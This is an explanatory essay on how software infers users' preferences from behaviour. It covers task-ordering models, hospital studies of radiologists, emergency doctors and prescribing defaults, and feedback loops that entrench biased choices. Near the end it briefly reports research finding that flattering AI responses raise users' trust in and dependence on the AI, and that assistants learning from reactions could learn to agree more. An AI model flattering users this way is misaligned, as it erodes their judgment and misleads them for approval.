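Even with a fair comparison, one person's overrides may be too few to learn from. Suppose the invoice software let 50 of the employee's changes stand and blocked 50 similar ones, and 10% of the first group and 20% of the second led to disputes. That difference is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. The software would probably have to combine results from many employees, which can hide large differences between them. In the bail study, the average result supported ignoring every judge's overrides, including those of the 10% who did better than the algorithm.

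## The order in which people take their work

Software often lets people choose which task to do next. Each time the invoice employee opens one item on her list, she passes over the others, so her ordinary work provides many comparisons without anyone asking her a question. An assistant can use these comparisons to estimate her priorities, then sort her list or decide what to remind her about.

### From a sequence to a ranking

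The Plackett–Luce model, a common way to make such estimates, applies the standard choice model again and again. The person picks a first task from the whole list, with probabilities proportional to exp(value), then picks a second from the tasks that remain, and so on. For three tasks, the probability of the order A, B, C is:

P(A, B, C) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V_C)) × exp(V_B) / (exp(V_B) + exp(V_C))

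Suppose the employee starts each morning with a routine reorder that takes 5 minutes, a supplier's question that takes 15, and an urgent dispute over a large invoice that takes 100. Her log for 100 mornings looks like this:

| Order | Mornings |
|---|---|
| Reorder, question, dispute | 45 |
| Question, reorder, dispute | 26 |
| Reorder, dispute, question | 15 |
| Dispute, reorder, question | 7 |
| Question, dispute, reorder | 4 |
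| Dispute, question, reorder | 3 |

The model fits this log closely if exp(V) is 6 for the reorder, 3 for the question and 1 for the dispute, which makes the values of V about 1.8, 1.1 and 0. Under the model, she picks the reorder first with probability 6/10 and the question next with probability 3/4, so the most common order occurs 45% of the time. If the software treats V as importance, it will rank the reorder as most important to her and the dispute as least, and may move the dispute to the bottom of her list.

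She may well think the dispute matters most but put it off because it's unpleasant, or because she habitually clears small items first. Or she may need a document that doesn't arrive until eleven, in which case the dispute wasn't really available when she picked the other two, although the model treats it as if it were. The model also treats a task's value as independent of what she has just finished. If she answers five shipping questions in a row because the first one put her in the right frame of mind, she will appear to especially like shipping questions.

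### When quick tasks should come first

Her usual order could also be the right one. The 2017 working paper *Task Selection and Workload*, by KC, Kouchaki and colleagues, mentions a rule often taught to practitioners, that doing the shortest task first minimizes the average wait. If the employee does the shortest of her three tasks first, she finishes them after 5, 20 and 120 minutes, an average of about 48. If she does the longest first, she finishes them after 100, 115 and 120 minutes, an average of about 112. Putting the dispute last delays it by only 20 minutes, and she may concentrate better once the small tasks are done.

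The rule needs adjusting if some delays cost more than others. Let w be the cost of each minute's delay to a task and t the time the task takes. Doing A before B makes B wait t_A minutes, at a cost of w_B × t_A. Doing B first costs w_A × t_B. So A should go first if:

w_A / t_A > w_B / t_B

Suppose delaying the dispute by a minute does five times as much harm as delaying either of the other tasks by a minute. The dispute should still go last because it takes so long. An employee who followed this rule would leave the same kind of log as one who was avoiding the dispute, and in both cases the model would rank her most important task at the bottom.

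Recording how long tasks take would help show whether she orders them by length. If she consistently answers one supplier's 15-minute questions before another's 15-minute questions, length can't be the reason. The calculation also assumes that no new work arrives. If quick tasks keep coming in all day, someone who always does the shortest task next may never start on the dispute.

### Radiologists who rearrange their queues

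Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are often given cases in a set order but can read them in a different one. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) studied 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists. The doctors tended to move up cases that were similar to the one they had just read or that they expected to finish quickly.

Cases reached the doctors' queues at random, so chance determined what else was waiting and how easily a doctor could find a shorter or more similar case. The researchers used these chance differences to estimate the effect of taking cases out of order, and found that it slowed doctors down. Comparing reading times directly would have been misleading, because the cases that doctors move up differ from the ones they leave.

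In most versions of the analysis in their online appendix, Ibanez and colleagues estimate that taking a case out of order added about 8% to 9% to its reading time, or around 25 seconds on a five-minute case, before any reduction for experience. The estimate was 5% in a version that also allowed for differences between hospitals. In most versions, the increase was 12% or 13% when the doctor picked the shortest case and 6% to 8% when they picked a similar case. But doctors read slightly faster when similar cases happened to come up in a row in the queue.

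The likely explanation is that searching takes time. To find the shortest case, a doctor has to estimate the length of every case in the queue, while a similar case is probably easier to spot and makes up some of the search time through repetition. Picking the shortest case also made the next one take about 3% longer.

These losses can cancel out the benefit of doing short cases first. Suppose three cases take 4, 5 and 6 minutes. In random order, a case is finished after 10 minutes on average, and sorting them from shortest to longest reduces this to 9.3. But if choosing adds 13% to the time for each of the first two, the average rises to 10.3, and the doctor would have done better to take the cases in queue order. Sorting is much more worthwhile for the employee's three tasks because their lengths differ so much.

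Experienced doctors departed from the queue more often but lost less time by doing so. They may have learned which departures were worthwhile, or become faster at searching. Either would explain the smaller loss, but they could also have departed more often out of growing habit. An experienced colleague's sequence is therefore not necessarily worth copying.

The study doesn't show that the doctors' preferred order was bad, either. If searching causes most of the loss, software that grouped similar cases before the doctor opened the queue might keep the benefit of that order without the lost time. Reading speed also isn't the only thing that matters, so spending an extra 25 seconds to read a worrying scan first is probably worthwhile.

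Pay can also influence the order. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes an analysis suggesting that remote radiologists put better-paid scans ahead of more urgent ones. A system that learned from the order of their reads might learn to prioritize scans by pay.

A hospital can avoid this problem by sorting cases without copying the order in which anyone takes them. DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases* reports on a Stanford model that predicts how likely a CT scan is to reveal something doctors can act on. In a simulation, moving the cases most likely to have such findings up the queue shortened the wait for patients who had them.

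### Easy patients on busy shifts

Workload can change which tasks people choose as well as how fast they do them. KC, Staats and colleagues (2020), in *Task Selection and Workload*, analyzed six years of data from a hospital emergency department. As the workload grew, doctors became more likely to choose easier patients. This seemed to increase the number of patients they treated per shift, but doctors who favored easy cases got through less work once the researchers adjusted for how complicated the cases were. Easier cases also did less to improve doctors' speed over time.

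The paper needs some care because one of its four authors is Francesca Gino, a former Harvard professor. According to GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties with star* (2025), a Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had manipulated data in at least four studies, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. Gino denies misconduct. In July 2026, Data Colada, the blog that first raised concerns about her work, reported that her lawsuit against Harvard was scheduled for trial in December.

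The journal's page for the paper shows no retraction notice. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, the other three authors say that Gino did not help collect the emergency department data. One of them, Bradley Staats, adds that Gino didn't analyze or review it. But Gino ran the paper's laboratory study, and the others say they never had its raw data. It therefore seems reasonable to use the hospital results and set aside the laboratory study, which attributed the choice of easy tasks to fatigue and a sense of progress.

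On the hospital evidence, the order in which a doctor takes patients depends partly on how busy the shift is. If the invoice employee behaves similarly, software trained on her choices in the last week of the quarter would learn to put easy invoices first, and might keep doing so in quiet weeks when she has time for the difficult ones. To avoid that, it would need to record her workload and the other tasks waiting each time she chose one. In their working paper, KC and colleagues reconstructed the list of patients available at each choice, but many workplace logs contain only the task that someone opened.

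### Claiming several patients at once

In many emergency departments, doctors choose patients from a shared list, and some claim several at a time. If one doctor claims two patients, the second has to wait for that doctor even if a colleague is free. Hathaway, Kagan and Jones (2026), in *One at a Time?*, examined 1.4 million visits to five departments. Patients claimed in a group stayed about 9% to 12% longer than patients whom the same doctor claimed one at a time under similar conditions.

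Claiming several patients at once could still make sense for the doctor, whose pay often depends partly on how many patients they treat. Hathaway and colleagues tested this with 203 healthcare workers, who made similar decisions in a simulated department. When pay depended on individual output, claiming several patients was the most profitable strategy, and 94% of participants did it. The same share did so when pay depended on the group's output, even though claiming one at a time was then more profitable. In a second experiment with 73 emergency doctors, all under group pay, 73% of those given no added hint also claimed several.

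Few studies of workplace behavior change the reward for an action and check whether people stop doing it. Habits largely persist after such changes, so claiming several patients looks like a habit, and doctors who did it described it as an ingrained professional one. But they also said they wanted to stay busy, which some of them might endorse as a goal in its own right. Professional habit also can't easily explain why the healthcare workers claimed several patients more often than the doctors did, since many of those workers had presumably never claimed an emergency patient before.

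Some participants may have overlooked the consequences. When the researchers added one sentence saying that claiming several patients could leave a partner idle, the share who did so fell by 17 percentage points in both experiments. Software that copied the original behavior would have preserved a mistake that a short explanation could correct.

### Ordering tests together or one at a time

Emergency doctors also differ in how they order imaging tests such as X-rays and CT scans. Some order several kinds at once, so the patient is in line for all of them from the start. Others order one, look at the result and then decide whether they need another. Comparing the two groups of patients directly would make the first approach look worse than it is, because patients with more serious problems are more likely to need several tests.

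Jameson, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Batching Advanced Imaging Tests in Emergency Departments*, used differences between doctors to get around this problem. Their main data came from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, where a computer assigned arriving patients to doctors in rotation, regardless of the patients' symptoms or how busy each doctor was. Doctors working comparable shifts therefore saw a similar mix of patients, and one who ordered tests together more often than colleagues probably did so out of personal style. For each patient, Jameson and colleagues measured the doctor's style using only that doctor's other patients, so the patient's own condition couldn't affect the measure. An early version of the research, *To Batch or Not to Batch* (2023), found that doctors who ordered tests together for one type of complaint tended to do so for others.

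The 2025 analysis covers 11,404 visits. Patients seen by the 10% of doctors most inclined to order tests together stayed 7.8% longer than patients seen by the 10% least inclined, or about 19 minutes longer on a four-hour stay. They also had 12.8 more imaging tests per 100 patients. The extra tests and a higher chance of hospital admission seemed to account for much of the delay. A doctor who waits for the first result sometimes finds that the second test is unnecessary.

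Jameson and colleagues also estimate a much larger effect for patients whose tests some doctors would have ordered together and others separately. For these patients, ordering tests together more than doubled the length of stay and added 1.4 tests per patient. This estimate requires a stronger assumption, that a doctor's style affects patients only through the decision to order tests together. The same method implies that this decision raises the chance of hospital admission by 44.5 percentage points, which seems like a large effect for the timing of an order. Doctors who order tests together may also be more cautious in other ways. The 7.8% figure is safer because it measures the effect of being assigned a doctor who tends to order tests together, including anything else that doctor does differently.

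At Massachusetts General Hospital, where assignment wasn't random, ordering tests together also led to more tests, but the estimated effect on length of stay was too imprecise to rule out chance.

A person's style also varies with circumstances. At the Mayo Clinic, doctors ordered tests together for 15.8% of patients under normal conditions but only 9.9% when the department was severely overcrowded. They also did so slightly less often as their shifts went on. Software that stored one fixed preference for each doctor would miss these changes and might suggest a full set of scans when the doctor had become more selective.

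Whether ordering tests together counts as a bad habit depends partly on what the extra tests achieve. The 2025 analysis found no clear effect on how often patients came back within 72 hours and had to be admitted. But *Variation in batch ordering of imaging tests in the emergency department*, an earlier, peer-reviewed analysis of a broader sample of 43,299 visits, found that such returns were 14.8% less common when a doctor's tendency to order tests together was one standard deviation above average. Because these returns are rare, that amounts to about two fewer per 1,000 patients, a difference the 2025 analysis may have missed with its smaller sample. A hospital that looked only at length of stay would want its software to discourage ordering tests together, but it might reasonably hesitate if it also counted returns.

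## How learned preferences reinforce themselves

A feedback loop between software and its user can make a slight preference look like a strong one.

Suppose the invoice software notifies suppliers of each payment, and the employee chooses between a short notice and an itemized one. When the screen favors neither option, she picks the short notice for 55% of payments. Assume she would endorse this pattern on reflection. A short notice is fine for a single invoice, but a supplier whose payment covers several invoices needs the details.

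Suppose a user chooses a short payment notice over an itemized one 55% of the time. The software can't predict which payments she will want to itemize, so its best guess is always the short notice, which it makes the default. In the standard choice model, her 55% share means log-odds of 0.2 in favor of the short notice. If the default adds 1.5, the log-odds rise to 1.7 and she picks the short notice 85% of the time. A model that leaves out the default attributes all 1.7 to her preferences, so the software infers a strong preference and stops offering the itemized notice.

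The notices she would endorse never changed. With the default in place, about 30 of every 100 suppliers get a short notice when she would have wanted to send an itemized one, and the number rises to 45 after the itemized option disappears. Meanwhile, the software appears to become more accurate. Its prediction that she will send a short notice was right 55% of the time on the neutral screen and 85% of the time with the default, and it is always right once she has no alternative.

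### Three loops

The example contains three loops, and only one of them necessarily changes the employee. In the first, the default raises the share of short notices, and the higher share seems to justify the default. This corrupts the data but doesn't change her. If the software went back to the neutral screen, her share of short notices would return to 55%.

Repetition creates a second loop by strengthening a habit. Suppose months of sending short notices add 0.5 to the log-odds that she picks one. On a neutral screen, she would now pick the short notice 67% of the time, although she would still endorse picking it 55% of the time. Restoring the neutral screen is a rough test of whether the software has changed her behavior or only its own records.

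The third loop starts when the software stops showing an option. This loop is the hardest to detect because, as with a "don't ask again" rule, the log can no longer record evidence against the profile. Under the default, she still sent 15 itemized notices per 100 payments, a sign that she sometimes wanted them, but with the option hidden she sends none.

### How much a default changes choices

Electronic prescribing offers good evidence about the first loop, because the software often fills in a quantity or a version of a drug that the prescriber can change. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) report a randomized trial at 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments in the Bronx. Half the sites kept their usual settings for new opioid prescriptions, typically 30 tablets or a blank, and the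 rest got a default of 10 tablets. Across 21,331 patients, the new default increased the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points.

At sites with the new default, the share rose from 38.3% to 54.1%, but it also rose from 28.4% to 36.0% at the comparison sites. A before-and-after study without those sites would have made the default's effect look about twice as large as it was.

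Other studies with weaker designs found larger effects. In *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*, Delgado, Shofer and Patel (2018) studied two emergency departments that had required prescribers to type in the number of opioid tablets before introducing a default of 10. They found that the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets more than doubled, but the overall number of tablets, which was already low, didn't fall.

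*Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* (Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues, 2025) examined a health system that set the default supply of statins, which lower cholesterol, to 90 days. It compared the change with the trend for a thyroid drug whose default stayed the same. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, went further with generic drugs by changing its software to substitute them automatically unless the prescriber ticked a box labeled "dispense as written."

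Converting these results to log-odds makes them easier to compare with the example:

| Study | Default | Design | Share before and after | Added log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachhuber and colleagues | 10 opioid tablets | Randomized trial | 38% to 54% (28% to 36% at comparison sites) | 0.3 |
| Delgado and colleagues | 10 opioid tablets | Before and after | 21% to 43% | 1.1 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 90-day statin supply | Before and after, with a comparison drug | 71% to 92% | 1.5 |
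| Penn Medicine | Generic drug | Before and after | 75% to 98% | 2.8 |

The 0.3 figure already subtracts the change at the comparison sites. So an effect of 1.5 is plausible for a strong default, but far from universal.

Details of the design also affect the result. Before Penn Medicine added the checkbox, it showed only generic drugs in search results and put brand names behind another tab. *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016) reports that this raised generic prescribing by only 5.4 points. The effect varied by type of drug. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review, gives increases of 10.5 points for beta blockers, 4 for statins and 2.1 for a class of stomach-acid drugs, though the last could be chance.

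Removing a default can change behavior too. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that prescribing fell after an emergency department removed the preset quantity for its most commonly prescribed opioid. If the removal caused the drop, the preset had been raising quantities that an observer could have mistaken for the prescribers' own preference. But this was a before-and-after study at a single hospital, and Bachhuber and colleagues describe mixed results from two earlier studies of removing defaults.

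### Retraining on influenced choices

The prescribing studies show that defaults change choices, but they don't examine systems that then learn from those choices. The evidence here on such systems comes from simulations.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users who each picked one item at a time from a ranked list. Users chose based on their own tastes and each item's position. They picked the tenth item over the first only if it appealed to them more than six times as much.

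In one version, the researchers trained each recommender once. Similar users' choices briefly became more alike, then returned to the level of similarity that ideal recommendations would have produced. In the other, they retrained the recommender at every step on all the choices so far, including those it had influenced. Users' choices then became more alike than their tastes justified, and the added similarity did not benefit them. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices had become most like someone else's.

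In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the data and the users' choices got worse even though each user's tastes stayed fixed. They also warn that developers may not notice the decline, because a recommender tested on records from an existing system will look better the more it resembles that system.

The stakes are higher when a prediction can help bring about the outcome it predicts. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a model predicts which intensive care patients will die. Suppose it wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and a doctor who trusts it provides comfort care instead of treatment. The patient then dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. The model then learns from that record when the hospital retrains it.

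Adam and colleagues simulated this process with data from 31,269 real intensive care stays, changing the recorded outcome to death whenever a simulated clinician trusted a false alarm. The false alarm rate started at 20%. It kept rising with each update when clinicians always trusted the model, and rose more slowly when they sometimes relied on their own judgment. In one comparison, a model that was never updated did better than one retrained on the altered records but worse than one retrained on accurate records.

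In one test by Adam and colleagues, false alarms became more frequent while a common measure of accuracy stayed about the same, because that measure depends only on whether the model ranks patients who die above patients who survive. They describe their simulation as a worst case. In the invoice example, the equivalent would be an employee who never changes the default.

A third simulation concerns options that users stop seeing. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a mathematical model by Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto. One recommender in the model scores quality by engagement and doesn't account for the familiarity some items gained from its own past recommendations. When users show little interest in an unfamiliar genre, the recommender gives that genre a low score, and eventually it stops recommending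 anything new.

These simulations show what would happen if people and systems behaved as the researchers assumed, but not how often or how quickly it happens in live systems.

### Changes in people

Experimental evidence suggests that biased software can change people's own judgments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was more happy or more sad on average. Half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their judgments chose it 65% of the time.

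A new set of 50 people then did the task with the algorithm. They judged each group of faces, saw the algorithm's answer and could then change their own. Before they worked with the algorithm, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. When they worked with it, their initial answers went from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the algorithm's answer for that group, so they were doing more than copying it. People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no such change.

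The algorithm exaggerated the bias for much the same reason that the invoice software always guesses the short notice. When individual answers are hard to predict, favoring the more common one improves accuracy. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the algorithm on two sets of answers with the same 3-point tilt toward "more sad." It reproduced the tilt when the answers were otherwise accurate, but chose "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random. Workflow logs are noisy too, so software that learns from them could easily turn a slight tendency into a fixed rule.

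In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that consistently overestimated the percentage led participants to raise their estimates, and they underestimated its influence. In a third experiment, participants looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. When asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, they chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

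These are judgments about faces, dots and jobs, and a preference for short notices may not change in the same way. The experiments also used different people at each stage and never retrained the algorithm on the people it had influenced. They therefore show each step of a feedback loop separately, without taking one person through it repeatedly. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the changes lasted.

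In the Bronx opioid trial, the default's effect grew by about 2 points after the first six months. This could reflect a lasting change in workplace behavior, with the habit strengthening over time, but it could also come from staff turnover or changing views about opioids.

Repeated behavior may also change preferences themselves. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that preferences and behavior shape each other, and that people care about how their preferences form. The employee might come to like short notices after sending hundreds of them, yet object on learning that her taste came from a default based on a 55% share. Whether that counts as an endorsed preference is partly a philosophical question, and even her choices on a neutral screen couldn't settle it.

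AI assistants with memory could strengthen existing views or working patterns by carrying an inferred preference from one task to the next. Research on flattery makes this plausible. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, summarizes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering AI responses can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, while increasing their trust in the AI and dependence on it. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, a system that learns from their reactions could learn to agree more.

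That study was about flattery, though, so it doesn't show that an assistant entrenches someone's working patterns by remembering them. To test this directly, researchers could give similar employees the same assistant for several months, with memory for only some of them, and then compare how both groups work with a neutral version of it.

### When the loop is useful

A stable default also saves effort. On the neutral screen, the employee has to make a choice for every payment, but with a default she has to act only on the exceptions. If the default changed whenever her recent behavior did, she would have to check it each time and would lose much of this benefit.

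If the default is good, the loop spreads good practice. Longer statin prescriptions need fewer refills, which makes it easier for patients to keep taking the drug. Before the change that Mehta and colleagues studied, Black and Hispanic patients, patients with Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and patients from poorer areas were less likely to get a 90-day supply. Afterward, these gaps disappeared for every group except Hispanic patients, whose gap with white patients shrank from 19.9 points to 6.9. The study didn't measure whether patients took more of their pills.

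Good effects can also last. Penn Medicine found that the increase in generic prescribing was still present two and a half years later. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* reports that the average opioid prescription after surgery was 35% smaller over the five years after a Connecticut health system lowered its default pill count. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway, because the number of opioid prescriptions in the state fell by 20% between 2017 and 2021.

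People can learn good judgment from software the same way they learn bias. When Glickman and Sharot's participants worked with an accurate algorithm in the dots task, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

Unlike the invoice software, the hospitals chose their defaults based on evidence about costs or health, and they kept the alternatives available. The software set its default because the employee had leaned slightly in that direction. After the change to generics, Penn Medicine's physicians asked for the brand name about 2% of the time for most drugs, but 22% of the time for Synthroid, a thyroid drug whose hormone levels differ from the generic's. Because physicians could still opt out, the hospital could see where its default fit poorly.

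Even a well-founded default can work poorly in some cases. In an exploratory analysis of the Bronx trial, the 10-tablet default had a worse effect for more tightly controlled opioids than for the others, by 4.8 points for repeat prescriptions and 1.7 points for emergency visits.

### Repairing the data

Chaney and colleagues recommend that developers at least record what the system was recommending when each person acted. For the supplier notices, the software would log both options, their order, which one was the default and when the default last changed. An analyst could then see that the share of short notices jumped on the day the default changed, suggesting that the new default caused the jump rather than a change in the employee's preference. Adam and colleagues propose a similar check for hospitals, testing whether a model's apparent hit rate rises once clinicians start using it.

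Logging alone doesn't correct anything, though, and it gives the employer a more detailed record of how each person works, which employees may reasonably dislike.

With a good log, the software can try to correct for the default by subtracting its effect. Taking 1.5 from 1.7 leaves 0.2, which gives the right answer of 55%. But it is hard to know how much to subtract. Using the estimate of 0.3 from the Bronx trial would put her preference for the short notice at 80%. Using the 2.8 from the generic drugs would put it at 25%, reversing her preference. A reliable correction probably requires an estimate for the particular screen, and perhaps for the particular person.

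Another correction gives more weight to choices that people rarely had the chance to make. Suppose the software offers the itemized notice on a random tenth of payments, using a neutral screen, and hides it on the rest. Over 1,000 payments, the employee picks it 45 times, so the raw log suggests that she wants it for only 4.5% of payments. Dividing by the probability that she could choose it gives a better estimate:

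4.5% / 0.1 = 45%

In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that similar weighting could make simulated users better off and their choices less alike. But the method magnifies chance errors along with the signal. Here the estimate comes from 100 neutral screens and has a standard error of about 5 points. The estimate is precise enough to reject the software's 85% figure for short notices, but not to tell whether she prefers short or itemized notices overall. If the software never offers the itemized notice, the probability is zero and the formula can't be used.

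So the corrections work best when the software deliberately varies what it shows. In Knight's model, too, moderate errors in the recommendations made simulated users more satisfied in the long run, because they came across things they would learn to like. At work, variation has more obvious drawbacks. The employee has to make 100 extra choices per 1,000 payments, and she may press Enter out of habit before noticing that the screen is different. As with overrides, some choices are also too risky to randomize.

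Adam and colleagues doubt that random variation would be acceptable to clinicians, who would lose trust in a model that gave different answers for two similar patients. An alternative is to vary a setting for everyone over longer periods. *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings* (Fernandez, 2020) describes a study that did this for 20 weeks at two California emergency departments. Every four weeks, the researchers randomly changed the default for common opioids to 5, 10 or 15 tablets or a blank, and prescribers could still enter any number. Prescriptions were smaller when the default was lower. However, each long block provides only one comparison, which a busy month or a new group of staff can distort.

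Neutral screens also can't show whether the employee would endorse a habit she has already formed. The software needs other evidence to learn that, such as her considered answer to a question.

The remaining remedy is to leave out choices that the system influenced. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, the best practical method dropped every new case in which the model had predicted death, whether or not the patient died. Its results came close to those of a method that used exact information about which records were wrong. However, the data became increasingly unbalanced, because the new records contained few deaths except those the model had failed to predict.

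The rule for excluding data has to depend on what the software showed, regardless of what the person did. If the invoice software drops only the payments where the employee accepted the default, the rest are all payments where she switched to the itemized notice, and the software would infer that she always wants one. To avoid this, it has to drop every payment that came with a default, even if she changed it, and learn only from neutral screens. That discards some of the most informative entries in the log. A hospital using the same rule for its generic drugs would lose the evidence that Synthroid is an exception.

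## Finding out what a person would endorse

Clicks alone can't show whether the invoice employee would endorse skipping the checklist. The software could ask her, rearrange the screen and see what she does, look at how long she took, wait to see whether she changes her mind, or show her its conclusion and let her correct it. These methods fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to combine them.

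### Asking directly

Software that learns people's ideals can leave them feeling better off, even if they follow its suggestions less often. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained one set of models on the actual preferences and another on the ideal ones.

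They then ran a preregistered experiment with 6,488 new participants. Each participant rated how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. The software then recommended one of ten other articles. Depending on the group, this was the article that, based on their ratings, the participant would probably most want to read, the one they would probably most want to read ideally, or a random one. The new participants never had to describe their ideals, because the models inferred these from patterns in other people's answers.

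The main comparison covered the 2,504 participants for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed:

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

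The ratings are on a 7-point scale. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen to, so the ratings don't come only from people who clicked on it.

The experiment measured reactions to one article in one survey session, with no follow-up. It used ten articles chosen for the large gaps between people's actual and ideal ratings, so ordinary articles would probably produce smaller differences. Feeling better off was also self-reported. Someone who thinks they should read about personal finance may feel better off after reading an article on it, even if they never save any money.

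Lyngs and colleagues point out that people's stated preferences can also depend on when someone asks and whether the options sound like gains or losses. The invoice software could ask, "Would you like to save half an hour a day?" or "Would you like to hide a list that caught two bad payments last year?" Both could accurately describe the same change. A fairer question would include both facts and come when she isn't rushing to meet a deadline.

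She may not be able to explain why she skips the list. According to *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), people who decide something intuitively often know what they decided but not how. The software would probably learn more by asking her to choose between two ways of working than by asking for her reasons.

Questions also have to appear where people will see them. *Compass* (2026) tested short reflection prompts inside a social media feed. People who saw the prompts felt significantly more in control of the feed than people whose controls were outside it. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference could be due to chance. One person whose controls were outside the feed forgot that they existed.

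If her answer contradicts her behavior, the software still needs a way to choose between them. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) gives two possible explanations for the mismatch. She may misunderstand her own desires, which would make her behavior the better guide, or she may be unhappy with her behavior and want to change it, in which case learning from it will reinforce what she wants to stop. One of the paper's examples is choosing high-impact tasks from a to-do list, where copying past choices could keep someone busy with minor work.

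### Changing the situation

The employee who skips 90% of the time might value skipping by 2.2 units, or she might slightly prefer the checklist but feel a pull of 2.7 toward Skip. The choice model gives different predictions for the two explanations when the layout changes:

| Layout | Share skipped if it's her preference | Share skipped if it's the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 90% | 90% |
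| Neutral screen | 90% | 38% |
| Whole pull moved to the checklist | 90% | 4% |

Twenty payments on a neutral screen would usually be enough to tell these two explanations apart, because she would skip about 18 times under the first and 7 or 8 times under the second. Smaller differences would take more payments to detect.

If the whole pull moves to the other option, the software can calculate both her preference and the pull. Let V be the value advantage of skipping and H the pull. The log-odds of skipping are V + H before the change and V − H after it, so:

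V = (log-odds before + log-odds after) / 2 = (2.2 − 3.2) / 2 = −0.5

H = (log-odds before − log-odds after) / 2 = (2.2 + 3.2) / 2 = 2.7

But a learned habit may not move with the layout. Suppose 1.0 of the pull comes from the highlighting and 1.7 from a habit of looking for the word "Skip" and clicking it. Moving the highlight to the checklist changes the log-odds to −0.5 + 1.7 − 1.0, or 0.2, so she still skips 55% of the time. The formula would put V at 1.2 instead of −0.5. The software would estimate that she'd skip 77% of the time without any pull, when the true figure is 38%.

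The opposite problem arises if Enter now opens the checklist, because she may open it repeatedly out of habit. The software should check whether she completes the list or closes it immediately. Timing also matters, because she may slip in the first few days and have formed a new habit a few months later.

If she still skips the checklist 90% of the time on every layout, that suggests a stable preference, but not necessarily one she would endorse, because she may not know what the checklist catches. The software could test this by telling her what it catches and seeing whether she still skips it. In a similar way, one added sentence made emergency doctors less likely to claim several patients at once. The software could also offer a shorter list to see whether she skips the current one mainly because of the effort.

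Such tests can backfire if the software automatically learns from them. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a "sleep reminder" campaign meant to reduce late-night use of a short-video platform. It increased late-night use by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. According to Luo, the campaign revealed unexpectedly high demand for the content it promoted, and the recommendation algorithm adjusted to meet that demand. Workflow software could avoid this by keeping test results out of a person's preference profile until someone has analyzed them.

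### Giving more weight to considered choices

The software could instead give more weight to choices that seem to involve more thought. *Human bias in algorithm design* suggests that recommendation systems should consider both how quickly people interact and what they say they want.

Suppose the employee handles 80 of 100 payments within three seconds and skips the checklist on 78 of them. She takes longer over the other 20 and skips it on 12. If the software counts each slow choice four times, her weighted share of skips is:

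(78 + 4 × 12) / (80 + 4 × 20) = 79%

Ignoring the quick choices completely gives a share of 60%. The log contains no evidence about whether a slow choice should count four times as much as a quick one, or ten times.

The slow payments probably also differ from the quick ones. If the slow ones involve new suppliers and large amounts, the 60% may show that she wants the checklist more often for difficult invoices rather than in general. It would be better to compare quick and slow choices on similar invoices.

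Speed can also be a sign of expertise. Just as physicians could recognize a familiar catheter alert, the employee may recognize a familiar invoice and check it at a glance. People also tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option, so she may be slowest when she has no clear preference. If her quick decisions lead to few errors, expertise becomes a more likely explanation, provided that the errors would be discovered.

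Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use a different sign of deliberation. They assume that people think more carefully when they rate something than when they choose it. In their model, each item has a lasting value, which they call enrichment, and an immediate appeal, which they call temptation. Both affect choices and ratings, but enrichment counts for more in ratings. With weights typical of their simulations:

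Choice score = 0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation

Rating score = 0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation

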